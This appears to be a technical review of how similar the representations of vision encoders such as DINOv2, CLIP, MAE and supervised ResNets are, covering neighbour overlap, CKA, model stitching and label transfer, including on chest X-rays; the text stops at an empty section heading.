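High overlap between vision encoders' nearest neighbors may reflect little more than shared categories. With one ImageNet photograph per class, the overlap for six pairs of encoders ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. With twenty per class, it rose to between 0.73 and 0.82, because every encoder could find ten neighbors of the same class for each image. The one-per-class scores are more informative for someone who wants to transfer labels more specific than a class name.

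### Shared neighbours, different distances

Koepke and colleagues also used RSA, which compares the order of all pairwise distances. On ImageNet photographs, encoders from the same family scored about 0.95, and DINOv2 scored about 0.82 with DINOv3. They describe this pair as cross-family, but DINOv3 is a direct successor to DINOv2, so 0.82 is probably higher than DINOv2 would score with CLIP or a supervised network.

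DINOv2 agreed with language models 51–58% as much as vision encoders agreed with each other when measured by RSA, and 83–92% as much when measured by CKA. The researchers traced this difference to a few dominant directions. When they kept only the three directions along which each model's embeddings varied most, the RSA between DINOv2 and a language model was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. CKA barely changed, because those three directions accounted for 80% of its weight. Each model ordered the images consistently along the weaker directions, so these weren't noise, but DINOv2 and the language model ordered the images differently.

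The same procedure lowered the score for a pair of vision encoders by only 0.02. This is encouraging for label transfer, since many useful labels probably depend on weaker directions. The result would be more encouraging if it covered many pairs with different training objectives.

You and colleagues approached the question of distances from the other side. They started with neighbours that two models share and then gave each shared neighbour less credit the more the models disagreed about its distance. After scaling the distances to a common range, they weighted each shared neighbour by

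w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the distances in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. Suppose that one model puts a neighbour 10% further away than the other does. Its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the calibrated neighbour overlap retained 85.6% of its value at a tolerance of τ = 1, 39.2% at τ = 0.1 and 5.8% at τ = 0.01. The spanning-tree measure declined almost identically, to 5.5%. Some decline was inevitable, because a smaller τ can only reduce the weights, and a tolerance of 0.01 is so strict that even good pairs might fail it. It is more informative that the advantage of more capable models, clear for shared neighbours alone, also shrank as the tolerance tightened.

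You and colleagues found the same pattern for video and text, but they didn't test pairs of vision encoders. If it holds there too, transferring a label by looking up an image's neighbours would be safer than copying a numerical threshold. For example, if images that score above 0.3 in CLIP are labelled "striped", that threshold should be chosen again for the other encoder.

### Supervised networks

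In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) made an early layer-by-layer comparison of training methods. They trained a ResNet-50 on small photographs in ten classes, once with class labels and once with SimCLR, a contrastive method that pulls together altered copies of one photograph and pushes different photographs apart. Measured by CKA, the two networks were similar through the middle layers and diverged quickly in the last few. In those last layers, the supervised network arranged images by class, while the SimCLR network became insensitive to cropping and colour changes.

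Both networks kept class information despite the divergence, since linear classifiers became more accurate with depth in each, right up to the final layers. A class label might therefore transfer well even between layers with low CKA similarity. A label such as "tinted blue" would be riskier, because SimCLR trains the network to ignore color changes. People most often choose the last layer for labels, but an earlier one may be worth trying.

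Architecture also affects how similar two encoders' representations are. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared supervised Vision Transformers with supervised ResNets. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a Vision Transformer, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The final third of the Vision Transformer was less similar to every ResNet layer. Matching layers by relative depth would therefore be misleading, and a low similarity score between a ResNet and a DINO transformer could come from the difference in architecture rather than from DINO's training without labels.

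Other early results conflict. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) reports high CKA among several self-supervised methods and notes that an earlier study found it low. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) found lower CKA between SimCLR and supervised networks than between networks trained by the same method from different random starts, even though layers from the SimCLR and supervised networks worked well when joined.

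*The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026), a more recent comparison, found much closer agreement. It compared the final embeddings of 12 encoders on 13,394 photographs. The encoders were mostly image classifiers such as ResNet-50, but also included DINOv2. The average CKA was 0.865, and calibration hardly changed it. This is some of the best evidence that supervised networks and DINOv2 share a good deal of structure.

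Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for label transfer. The photographs come from Imagenette, which has only ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Any competent encoder will separate a church from a petrol pump, and that separation alone can produce a high CKA. CLIP is also missing from the list of models compared, although Radwan's introduction names it among the encoders that converge. The 0.865 result is therefore much stronger evidence about moving a label between a supervised network and DINOv2 than about moving one out of CLIP.

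### MAE as the outlier

Radwan added an MAE and a convolutional relative of it to the other 12 encoders, and reported a calibrated CKA of only 0.116 for them. Radwan describes this figure in one place as the two models' agreement with each other, and in another as the separation between them and the other 12. If the first description is right, the figure comes from a single pair of models. Neighbour overlap showed a similar gap, with the 12 encoders scoring about five times as high.

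The gap between the groups depends heavily on the images. The ratio was 7.4 on Imagenette but only 1.22 in a comparison that spanned photographs, medical scans, satellite pictures and microscopy. MAE seems to differ most from other encoders in how it arranges familiar object classes. That fits its training on pixels, which does little to group images of churches together.

Radwan claims more broadly that encoders share their main directions of variation. To test this, Radwan joined the embeddings from five encoders into one long list of numbers per image, then found the 16 directions along which these lists varied most in each of the four image domains. To compare two domains, Radwan projected the same images onto both sets of directions and computed the CKA of the results. The median CKA was 0.679, against 0.19 for random directions and 0.263 for directions derived from raw pixels. It fell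 to 0.604 when sketches, depth maps, infrared pictures and galaxies were added.

The five encoders' embeddings were joined before the comparison, so these scores show that similar arrangements of images recur across domains, not that the encoders agree. The directions also differ between domains. By a stricter test, two domains shared only about 4.5% of the 16-dimensional space, and the rest matched only after rotation. A direction that means "round" for photographs may not mean "round" for microscope slides, even within one encoder. Radwan could clearly name only seven of the 16 directions.

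One of Radwan's training runs suggests that networks learn the shared structure early. A ResNet-50 reached a CKA of 0.58 with the common directions after five of its 50 passes through the data, when its accuracy was 46%. Accuracy then rose to 76% without the network becoming more like the others, as its CKA stayed between 0.50 and 0.58.

### Whether similarity holds on other images

As MAE's changing position shows, a similarity score from one dataset may not describe the same encoders on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tested this with 64 vision models and 23 datasets. It computed the CKA of every pair of models on each dataset, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.756, so the ranking of pairs carries over fairly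 well, though far from perfectly.

Training objective was the main influence on this consistency, while architecture and model size mattered less. Comparisons among self-supervised models were the most consistent, and those between an image–text model such as CLIP and a supervised model were the least. A published similarity score is therefore a weak basis for moving CLIP's labels to a supervised ResNet. The researchers suggest that both kinds of model become tied to the categories in their training data, in different ways, and so diverge on images outside those categories. However, they couldn't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. For example, only image–text models had been trained on the largest datasets.

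Image–text models were the most alike as a group, while self-supervised models had lower similarity scores that were more predictable from one dataset to another. Pairs with middling scores varied the most across datasets, whereas very similar and very dissimilar pairs tended to stay that way. A CKA of 0.5 between two encoders on ImageNet is therefore a particularly poor guide to their CKA on X-rays or aircraft.

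The study also found many pairs of models that both classified ImageNet images well despite having dissimilar representations (low CKA). On datasets confined to one kind of subject, like flowers, such pairs were largely absent. This is likely because models can classify ImageNet images correctly using different cues, including the background, while telling similar flowers apart requires particular features. The researchers conclude that whether the Platonic hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

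Later work supports the emphasis on data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone probably don't explain similarity, since every embedding depends on both the model and the image. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) suggests that the training objective also matters in specialised fields.

### Is partial agreement what the hypothesis predicts?

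Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that nobody should expect full agreement yet. Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge completely only when their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, agreement is limited by the information the inputs share and by what each model can represent. The highest image–text overlap in their experiments was only 0.16, and they left open whether the remainder was noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the overlap, as expected if shared information limits agreement.

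Koepke and colleagues tested this reply with increasingly rich captions, which should close the gap if missing information is the whole problem. Agreement rose with caption length at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, still well below the agreement between vision encoders. Language models agreed closely with one another on the fine ordering of captions within a class, at 0.94–0.98. The captions evidently contained fine distinctions that language models could use, but DINOv2 arranged the same images differently.

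This is good evidence against the reply's claim about information, but weaker evidence against its claim about capacity. When Koepke and colleagues measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, more capable language models didn't keep becoming more similar to DINOv2. The upward trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary language prediction. They checked several sizes of DINOv2 but left to future work what happens when vision and language models improve together.

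The argument about information is much weaker for two vision encoders, because both receive the same image. Training can still teach an encoder to discard information, as DINO's does with changes of colour, so there may still be a limit to how similar two encoders can become. MAE is harder to reconcile with convergence. Huh and colleagues count its many random reconstruction problems among the objectives that should narrow the range of possible representations, yet it is the clearest outlier in Radwan's comparison. A defender could answer that MAE's embeddings are weak without fine-tuning, and that weak models are expected to differ.

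That answer is plausible, but without an independent measure of the ceiling, it could explain almost any low score. The trend is easier to test. If the hypothesis is right, each new generation of DINO and CLIP should agree more than the last when compared on the same images and at the same k, including on distinctions finer than object class.

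## What model stitching tests

A similarity score compares two sets of embeddings but doesn't show whether one network could use the other's features. Model stitching tests this directly by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measuring how well the combination performs. Networks with low CKA similarity sometimes pass this test, but how strongly a pass supports moving a label depends mostly on how the joining layer is trained.

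### The procedure

1. Choose a source network, a target network and a task that the target performs well, such as classifying ImageNet photographs.
2. Keep the source's layers up to some point and the target's layers after some point. Freeze all their weights.
3. Insert a small joining layer that turns the source's features into the format the target's next layer expects.
4. Train the joining layer and nothing else.
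5. Compare the combined network's accuracy on new images with the target's own accuracy.

The combined network computes

h(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

where A₁ is the early part of the source, T is the joining layer and B₂ is the later part of the target. T is usually a matrix plus an offset, applied in the same way at every position in the image. It has to be simple because a powerful joining layer could learn the task by itself. The loss of accuracy relative to the target is called the stitching penalty. It can differ between the two directions, unlike CKA.

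If the join is at the final embedding, B₂ is only a classifier. Stitching then maps A's embeddings into B's embedding space and scores them with B's class directions, which is the same operation as moving a label on an output class.

### From AlexNet to self-supervised networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced joining layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They tested them on AlexNet, an early convolutional network that misclassified 43% of ImageNet validation images, by replacing its first layers with those of another network trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of scene photographs. Without a joining layer, the error exceeded 99%. With one, the first convolutional layer of either network worked as well as AlexNet's own. With all five convolutional layers replaced, the error was 50% for the ImageNet network and 65%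 for the Places network, which suggests that later layers are more specific to their training task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak extended the test to networks trained with different objectives in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They joined ResNet-50s trained with DINO, SimCLR and another self-supervised method to a supervised ResNet-50, and the penalty was at most about five percentage points at any layer. In a smaller experiment with SimCLR, the penalty never exceeded three points, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. The two measures can disagree because a joining layer can discard features the task doesn't need, including noise that can lower CKA.

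Bansal and colleagues also trained a network only to separate animals from objects, then joined it to one that distinguished ten classes. The first half of its layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own, but later layers did not, presumably because they had lost some of the information needed to tell a cat from a dog. Stitching revealed the loss because the ten-class task required that distinction. Testing only animals against objects would probably have missed it.

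*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of training the joining layer, T. Direct matching uses least squares to fit T's output for each image as closely as possible to the target's features for that image. Task training adjusts T to improve the combined network's final output. With two ResNet-20s trained from different random starts, task training restored nearly all the accuracy at most layers, while direct matching failed badly at several.

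However, as task training improved the output, the transformed features moved away from the target's. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself while penalizing CKA, and pushed CKA below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching. This is compatible with Csiszárik and colleagues' result, because the bound doesn't imply that low CKA causes high error.

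Another of their experiments comes closer to transferring a label. They joined an ImageNet network to one trained to predict 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. At the deepest join, direct matching gave 96% of the target's accuracy, even though it used no attribute labels and left the target's classifier unchanged. Always guessing each attribute's more common answer would give 88% of the target's accuracy, so direct matching closed about 64% of the gap between guessing and the target. Task training closed about 76%. The ImageNet network evidently kept a good deal of information about attributes it was never trained to predict.

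### Stitching DINOv2, CLIP and their successors

Most of these networks were small or trained on the same images. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, tested large Vision Transformers trained on different data with different objectives: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP 2. Each has 24 layers. Their main task used satellite images from the fMoW dataset. They took a balanced subset with 62 land-use categories, 14,260 training images and 1,612 test images.

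They trained the joining layer, a small two-layer network, in three ways:

- Matching at the join makes its output resemble the target's features at the same layer, as in direct matching.
- Matching at the output passes its result through the target's remaining layers and makes the final features resemble the target's final features.
- Task training uses the land-use labels.

Neither kind of matching uses labels, so the researchers then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features. They also tried each kind of matching as a first stage before task training. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of DINOv2 joined to SigLIP 2.

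| Training of the joining layer | Layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching at the join | 49.4 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| Matching at the output | 51.4 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 54.7 |
| Task training alone | 25.1 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Matching at the join, then task training | 33.1 | 59.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Matching at the output, then task training | 51.7 | 61.1 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

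For comparison, a linear classifier reached 46.7% on the unmodified DINOv2 and 53.5% on the unmodified SigLIP 2.

The same two networks at the same layer gave either 25.1% or 51.7%, depending only on how the joining layer was trained. Mai and colleagues suggest that task training fails at layer 2 because the error signal has to pass back through many frozen layers to reach the joining layer. Task training that started from a match at the join still finished at 33.1%, lower than the 49.4% from matching alone. Even the best result at layer 2 was slightly below SigLIP 2's own 53.5%.

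Matching at the join can leave large errors at the output because it weights errors of the same size equally, while the later layers magnify some and shrink others. Suppose the later layers multiply one feature by 10 and another by 0.1. A joining layer that gets the first feature wrong by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01 at the join, and one that gets the second wrong by 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. Matching at the join selects the first joining layer, even though its error at the output is 1 and the other's is 0.05. In a real network, the magnification also depends on the image and can build up over many layers.

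Mai and colleagues joined SigLIP 2 to DINOv2 and measured the errors at the join and in the final features. Matching features at the join left tiny errors there but much larger ones in the final features, especially when the join was early. Matching at the output greatly reduced the final errors and kept those at the join about as small. Someone whose labels belong to the final embedding should therefore measure the error there, even if the join is earlier.

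### The self-stitch control

At layer 22, the best stitched network beat SigLIP 2's own linear classifier by 18 points. Some of this gain could come from adding a trainable layer and adapting it to satellite images. To test this, Mai and colleagues stitched each network to itself, inserting the same joining layer at the same position and training it in the same way. These self-stitched networks had the extra layer but no features from a second network.

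| Source → target, layer 22 | Stitched | Source alone | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2 → CLIP | 71.9 | 69.9 | 60.7 |
| CLIP → DINOv2 | 64.0 | 60.7 | 69.9 |
| DINOv3 → SigLIP 2 | 72.4 | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv3 | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 |

Most of the 18 points disappear in this comparison because self-stitched SigLIP 2 also reached 68.9%, leaving an advantage of two to three points. Mai and colleagues attribute this advantage to complementary strengths of the two networks, and found similar gains in classifying species and aircraft. On the satellite images, though, DINOv2 joined to SigLIP 2 correctly classified 54 images that both controls got wrong, and misclassified 52 that both got right. The control is good evidence that the networks are compatible for this task, but weaker evidence that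 stitching combines their knowledge.

The control also shows that direction matters. CLIP did well as a target but poorly as a source, which the researchers attribute to early layers that discard information the target can't recover. This is encouraging for label transfer, because applying CLIP's text labels to DINOv2's images requires moving DINOv2's features into CLIP.

The self-stitch control doesn't show that a direction in the target keeps its meaning, because Mai and colleagues trained a new linear classifier for every stitched network. The word "port" could correspond to a different direction in the stitched network than in the original target without lowering the accuracy. A test of label transfer would have to keep the target's existing label directions fixed.

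### Can networks with different information pass?

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that a successful stitch doesn't show that two networks represent the same information. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognize the background colour while ignoring the digit. They then trained a joining layer on images in which each digit always had its own colour. The colour network stitched successfully into the digit network at every layer they tried, with higher accuracy than the digit network achieved alone.

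The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so they repeated the test without digits. A network trained on plain patches of colour, joined to a digit classifier and tested on colour patches, scored 100%. They then replaced the source with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each class. Joined to the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, the noise also scored 100%, compared with the classifier's 76% on real photographs.

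Smith and colleagues explain that the joining layer only has to send each cluster to the part of the target's space that produces the right answer. Ten cluster centres in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so a matrix can send them to any ten points. If the clusters are tight enough, the surrounding points land in the right region too. Accuracy fell as Smith and colleagues made their noise clusters more spread out.

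The stitching matrix can equally well send clusters to the wrong classes. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined it so that pictures of a 7 came out as "8", pictures of an 8 as "9", and so on. The rejoined network lost little or no accuracy on the shifted labels, especially in later layers. Both halves came from the same network, yet a text label attached to any class in the second half would have been wrong for every image.

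Huh and colleagues cite stitching among the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Smith and colleagues answer that a shared model of reality can't explain why an ImageNet network also stitches into one trained on recordings of birdsong. This is a strong objection to using stitching alone as evidence of convergence. It shows that a stitching layer trained on a task would succeed about as well if DINO and CLIP represented different things, but not that they do.

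### Simple joining layers and feature matching

One reply is that a sufficiently simple joining layer can't create agreement. Bansal and colleagues tested this with an untrained network as the source and found a high penalty, particularly at later layers. Their test rules out a joining layer that learns the whole task from unstructured features, but not one that relabels clusters the source has already formed. Smith and colleagues used the same restricted type of joining layer and still got their results. Allowing only rotations and reflections wouldn't always help either, because such a map can swap any two cluster centres if all the centres are equally far apart.

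Training the joining layer to match the target's features is a better safeguard than training it on the task. For a picture of a 7, the layer has to reproduce the target's own features for that picture, so it can't send all the 7s to the region for 8. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested both methods on layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Feature matching always passed this test, while task training passed 64% of the time in a ResNet-18 and 24% in a small Vision Transformer.

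Balogh and Jelasity attribute these failures to features that the target never normally receives but that still produce the right answer. This would also help explain why *Model Stitching* (2023) found earlier that layers at very different depths can be stitched with high accuracy.

Feature matching still can't separate two cues that always occur together. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a source network on small photographs with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. The source relied almost entirely on these pixels. The target network had learned from ordinary photographs, yet feature matching gave high agreement in deep layers. The joining layer could translate the pixel that marked cats into the target's features for cats, because the pixel and the cats appeared in the same images. The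 stripes and dry grass described earlier would cause the same problem.

To solve this, they fit the joining layer on synthetic images. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the source represents it almost exactly as it represents the original. If the source relies on the added pixels, the synthetic version of a cat photograph must contain those pixels but need not show a cat. The target then produces quite different features for it, so the joining layer can't learn a useful mapping. On real test photographs with the same kind of added pixels, agreement between the pixel network and the target fell to chance in the deep layers.

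This test is demanding, and it also lowered agreement between networks with less serious differences, such as supervised and SimCLR training, though by a smaller amount. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check these scores against. They also tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how DINO and CLIP would score.

### What success and failure mean for a text label

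If a stitch succeeds after training on a task, the source encoder's representations separate the task's classes in a form the joining layer can use. This supports transferring labels for those classes, provided the target's classifier stayed fixed and the paired images don't tie each class to an irrelevant cue.

Model stitching provides almost no evidence about a concept that the task never used. In the zebra example, suppose the task is to separate striped things from plain ones. A joining layer could preserve the stripe score and reverse the sign of the animal score. The zebra at (2, 1) would then land at (2, −1), where the striped shirt belongs. Accuracy on stripes would be perfect, but the label "animal" would now apply to shirts.

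The joining layer has the same freedom in larger tasks. A linear classifier's choice among 62 classes depends on at most 61 directions in the embedding. If the models are joined at a final embedding with 1,024 dimensions, the joining layer can change the other 963 in any way without affecting the classifier's answers. A label such as "snow-covered" could depend mostly on those dimensions.

Feature matching gives more reason to expect unused concepts to transfer, because it penalizes errors in every direction. Mai and colleagues trained joining layers at layer 22 by matching final features on 1.1 million general images, without satellite categories. With DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP 2 as the target, a new linear classifier then reached 53.8% on the satellite images, compared with 54.7% when the joining layer had been fitted to satellite images. The joining layer had preserved the information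 needed for the new classes, but because the classifier was newly trained, the result again doesn't show whether existing text directions would have worked. A small average error doesn't show this either, since a concept that accounts for little of the variation in the embeddings also contributes little to the average. The error along the label's own direction is much more informative.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. Smith and colleagues point out that the features may be incompatible, or training may have missed a good map. The joining layer may also be too simple. When Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 at layer 2, they got 26.1% with a linear layer and 51.7% with their two-layer network. Even if the features at layer 2 really were incompatible, that would matter little for a label that belongs to the final embedding, and a network that confuses many classes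 may still represent "striped" well.

A failed stitch is good evidence against transferring a particular label when the self-stitch control works, several ways of training the stitch fail at the layer the label describes, and a linear classifier trained directly on the source encoder's features can't find the concept either. The source then probably doesn't represent the concept in a form that a linear map could recover.

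## Whether similarity scores predict that labels will transfer

A similarity score averages over many directions in the embedding space, but a label usually depends on only one. Two small examples show that CKA can therefore be a poor predictor of whether a particular label will transfer. The score is far too high in one example and far too low in the other.

### Two worked examples

Principal component analysis splits an encoder's embeddings into uncorrelated components and orders them by how much the images vary along each one. Let λᵢ be the variance of the first encoder's component i, μⱼ the variance of the second encoder's component j, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between those two components across the images. Linear CKA is then

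CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

Each pair of components contributes its squared correlation, multiplied by both variances.

Suppose that two encoders share a component for brightness, which has a variance of 100 in each. Each encoder also has a second component with a variance of 1. In the first encoder it measures stripes, and in the second it measures camera tilt. If the three properties are uncorrelated,

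CKA = (100 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999

Nothing in the second encoder correlates with stripes, so no linear map can carry the label "striped" into it.

Now suppose that both encoders measure brightness and stripes, but with the variances swapped. Brightness has a variance of 100 in the first encoder and 1 in the second, and stripes the reverse. Then

CKA = (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 0.02

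A linear map that divides brightness by 10 and multiplies stripes by 10 exactly turns the first encoder into the second, so every label on a direction transfers without loss even though their CKA is near zero.

Calibrating against shuffled pairings would barely change either score, because neither is due to chance. Other similarity measures are also higher for the first pair, which loses the label, than for the second, which keeps it. With 1,000 images, normally distributed components and k = 10, neighbour overlap is roughly 0.3 for the first pair and a little over 0.1 for the second. Procrustes similarity, which multiplies standard deviations where CKA multiplies variances, gives 0.99 and 0.20, a less extreme difference than CKA gives but in the same order.

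*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that linear CKA is the normalized average agreement between the outputs of linear readouts from two encoders. The paper fits both readouts to the same target, which assigns a value to every image, with a penalty on large weights. The average is over random targets with equal variance and no correlation between images.

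A label is just one of those targets. In the first example, the two readouts of stripes don't agree at all, but this hardly affects the average. Reading out a component with little variance requires large weights, but the penalty keeps them small, so such components produce weak outputs.

Penalizing the size of the readout's output instead of its weights turns the average into a different measure, the mean squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA pairs up the directions in two encoders that correlate most strongly. The measure is 0.5 in the first example and 1 in the second, which describes both fairly. However, it does not change under any invertible linear map, so, as Kornblith and colleagues pointed out, it needs many more images than the embeddings have dimensions. Harvey and colleagues also suggest comparing readouts for a fixed target. Someone with labelled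 images can do this for the label in question and avoid the average.

### Eighteen encoders on chest X-rays

Real encoders might avoid these extremes, so it is useful to measure similarity and label transfer on the same models. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 18 public encoders, including DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and several trained on X-rays or tissue slides.

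On 2,500 chest radiographs, two trained encoders shared on average 0.091 of an image's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give 0.004, but a network with random weights shared 0.036 with the trained encoders. The random network is a more demanding baseline than chance because an untrained network still tends to give similar outputs for similar pixels. In four other kinds of medical image, the average overlap ranged from 0.091 for mammograms to 0.300 for tissue slides.

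The neighbours that encoders did share had little to do with disease. Overlap was much higher for some radiographs than for others, and the source dataset by itself explained 48% of this variation. The direction of the X-ray view explained 36%, and the medical findings only 10%. Closeness in the embeddings didn't match clinical judgement either. When a radiologist chose which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, the encoders made the same choice 43–51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Two radiologists agreed on 73 of 100 such choices.

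These results might suggest that labels would transfer badly. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this for 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and all 306 ordered pairs of encoders:

1. Train a linear classifier for the finding on the old encoder's embeddings, using up to 25,000 labelled radiographs.
2. Pass unlabelled radiographs through both encoders and fit a linear map from the new embeddings to the old ones by least squares.
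3. For each test radiograph, compute the new embedding, map it into the old space and apply the old classifier.

Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Retention is the classifier's AUROC after transfer divided by its AUROC on the old encoder.

Average retention rose with the number of unlabelled radiographs used to fit the map, from 0.937 with 2,048 to 0.987 with 4,096, 1.008 with 8,192 and 1.024 with 25,000. The smallest set was probably too small, since some of the encoders have embeddings of 1,536 numbers. Without a map, the old classifier can only run on a new encoder with embeddings of the same width. For the 66 ordered pairs where this was possible, the average AUROC was 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The encoders therefore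 shared a lot of usable structure, but almost none of it lay along the same coordinates.

Retention can exceed 1 because the new encoder may represent a finding better than the old one did. For example, a classifier for fluid around the lungs had an AUROC of 0.886 on RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder, and 0.894 after transfer to the encoder of MedGemma, a medical vision–language model. A classifier trained directly on MedGemma's embeddings reached 0.891. Across all encoder pairs and findings, transferred classifiers scored on average 0.011 higher than classifiers trained directly on the new encoder. The maps used for transfer were fitted on up to 25,000 radiographs, and the direct classifiers were trained with up to 25,000 labels.

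A transfer can succeed despite low neighbour overlap because a fitted map can rescale directions, as in the second worked example. These results are strong evidence that low overlap should not rule out a transfer. They are weaker evidence that CLIP's text labels will transfer as well, because these classifiers learned their directions from image embeddings, and text embeddings lie elsewhere in the space.

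### Why retention flatters a transfer

AUROC starts at 0.5 for a useless classifier, so a ratio of two AUROCs makes a poor transfer look better than it is. If a classifier falls from 0.75 to 0.65, its retention is 0.87. But it began 0.25 above chance and ended 0.15 above, so it kept only 0.60 of what exceeded chance. Even a fall from 0.75 to 0.50, which destroys the classifier, counts as 0.67 retained. The chance-corrected version is

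corrected retention = (AUROC after − 0.5) / (AUROC before − 0.5)

The result for the linear map still holds after this correction. The encoders' average AUROCs ranged from 0.725 to 0.794. A classifier that starts at 0.76 and has a retention of 0.987 would have an AUROC of 0.75 after transfer, which keeps 0.96 of its original excess over chance.

The correction matters more for the other method Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried, which describes each radiograph by its similarities to 1,024 anchor radiographs instead of fitting a map. This method's retention was 0.866, measured against a classifier trained on the new encoder's own anchor similarities. If that classifier has an AUROC of 0.75, the moved classifier has about 0.65, as in the example above.

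A comparison with freshly trained classifiers is easier to interpret. The classifier moved through anchors beat one trained on 50 labelled radiographs by 0.023 but lost by 0.009 to one trained on 200, so anyone who can label 200 images would do slightly better by training a new classifier. The choice of anchors was probably not the main problem, though it may have hurt a little. All 1,024 anchors showed one of four findings, but a broader set of 4,096 raised retention only to 0.880.

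Corrected retention has its own weakness because its denominator is tiny when the original classifier is barely better than chance. For example, a change in AUROC from 0.52 to 0.54 gives a corrected retention of 2. Reporting both AUROCs avoids this problem.

### The loss of left and right

An average over findings can also hide that one kind of label fails to transfer. The researchers repeated the test on 50,000 bedside radiographs whose reports record whether a finding is present, how severe it is and which side of the body it affects. The side classifiers had to distinguish findings only on the right from findings only on the left, at the same severity. The last two columns below are calculated from the average AUROCs.

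| Label and method | AUROC before | AUROC after | Retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, linear map | 0.767 | 0.787 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Severity, linear map | 0.645 | 0.674 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Side, linear map | 0.730 | 0.705 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Side, anchors | 0.680 | 0.572 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The linear map kept most of the information about side, while the anchors lost more than half of it. The difference can be large. When a classifier for the side of a collapsed lung region was transferred from RAD-DINO to MedGemma, its score rose from 0.893 to 0.915 through the linear map but fell from 0.930 to 0.727 through anchors. The two encoders had the same neighbour overlap in both cases, so whether the transfer was good or poor depended on the method.

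How well the labels transferred also depended on the new encoder. Classifiers trained directly on an encoder's embeddings to recognize the side had AUROCs of 0.90–0.92 for four encoders developed for medical or biomedical images, but only 0.63–0.69 for four general-purpose encoders trained on natural images. Across all transfers of side labels through the linear map, the moved classifier's AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.73 with that of a classifier trained directly on the new encoder. This makes sense because a map can't supply information that the new encoder doesn't represent.

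### Does overlap predict retention?

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested whether classifiers transferred with less loss between encoders with higher neighbour overlap. For each of the 153 encoder pairs, they averaged retention through the linear map over both directions and all 14 findings. This average had a rank correlation of 0.625 with overlap, or 0.535 after the chance correction.

This association is real but easy to overrate. The researchers added this analysis after fixing their hypotheses. In their planned test, which used the anchor method, the correlation was only 0.240 and was not statistically significant once they accounted for each encoder appearing in 17 pairs. Among pairs in which both encoders had learned by self-distillation (DINO's method) or masked image modelling, the correlation was 0.83. Most of those pairs share the DINOv2 training recipe, so overlap may be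 more useful for comparing closely related encoders than for comparing CLIP with DINO.

The differences that overlap predicted were also small. Averaged by old encoder, retention through the linear map ranged from 0.934 to 1.045. Overlap helped rank pairs in a group where most transfers worked, which is much easier than identifying a transfer that will fail. Each pair's retention was an average over 14 findings, so the correlation doesn't show which finding would transfer worst.

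### One hundred and one controlled models

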